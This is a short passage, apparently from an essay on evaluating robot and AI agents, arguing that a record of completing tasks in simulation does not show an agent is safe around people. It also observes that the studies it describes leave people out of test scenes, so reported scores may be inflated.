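Evidence that an agent can complete a task isn't evidence that it will avoid causing harm, which has to be tested separately both in simulation and in the real world. A robot that has loaded a thousand simulated dishwashers may well be able to load a real one, but that record doesn't show that it would be safe alone in a kitchen with a toddler and a drawer of knives.

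Developers can check how much an omission matters by restoring the missing condition in some tasks, as Wang and colleagues did with time. None of the studies described here compares scores on the same chores with and without people in the room, so we don't yet know how much leaving people out has raised the scores.
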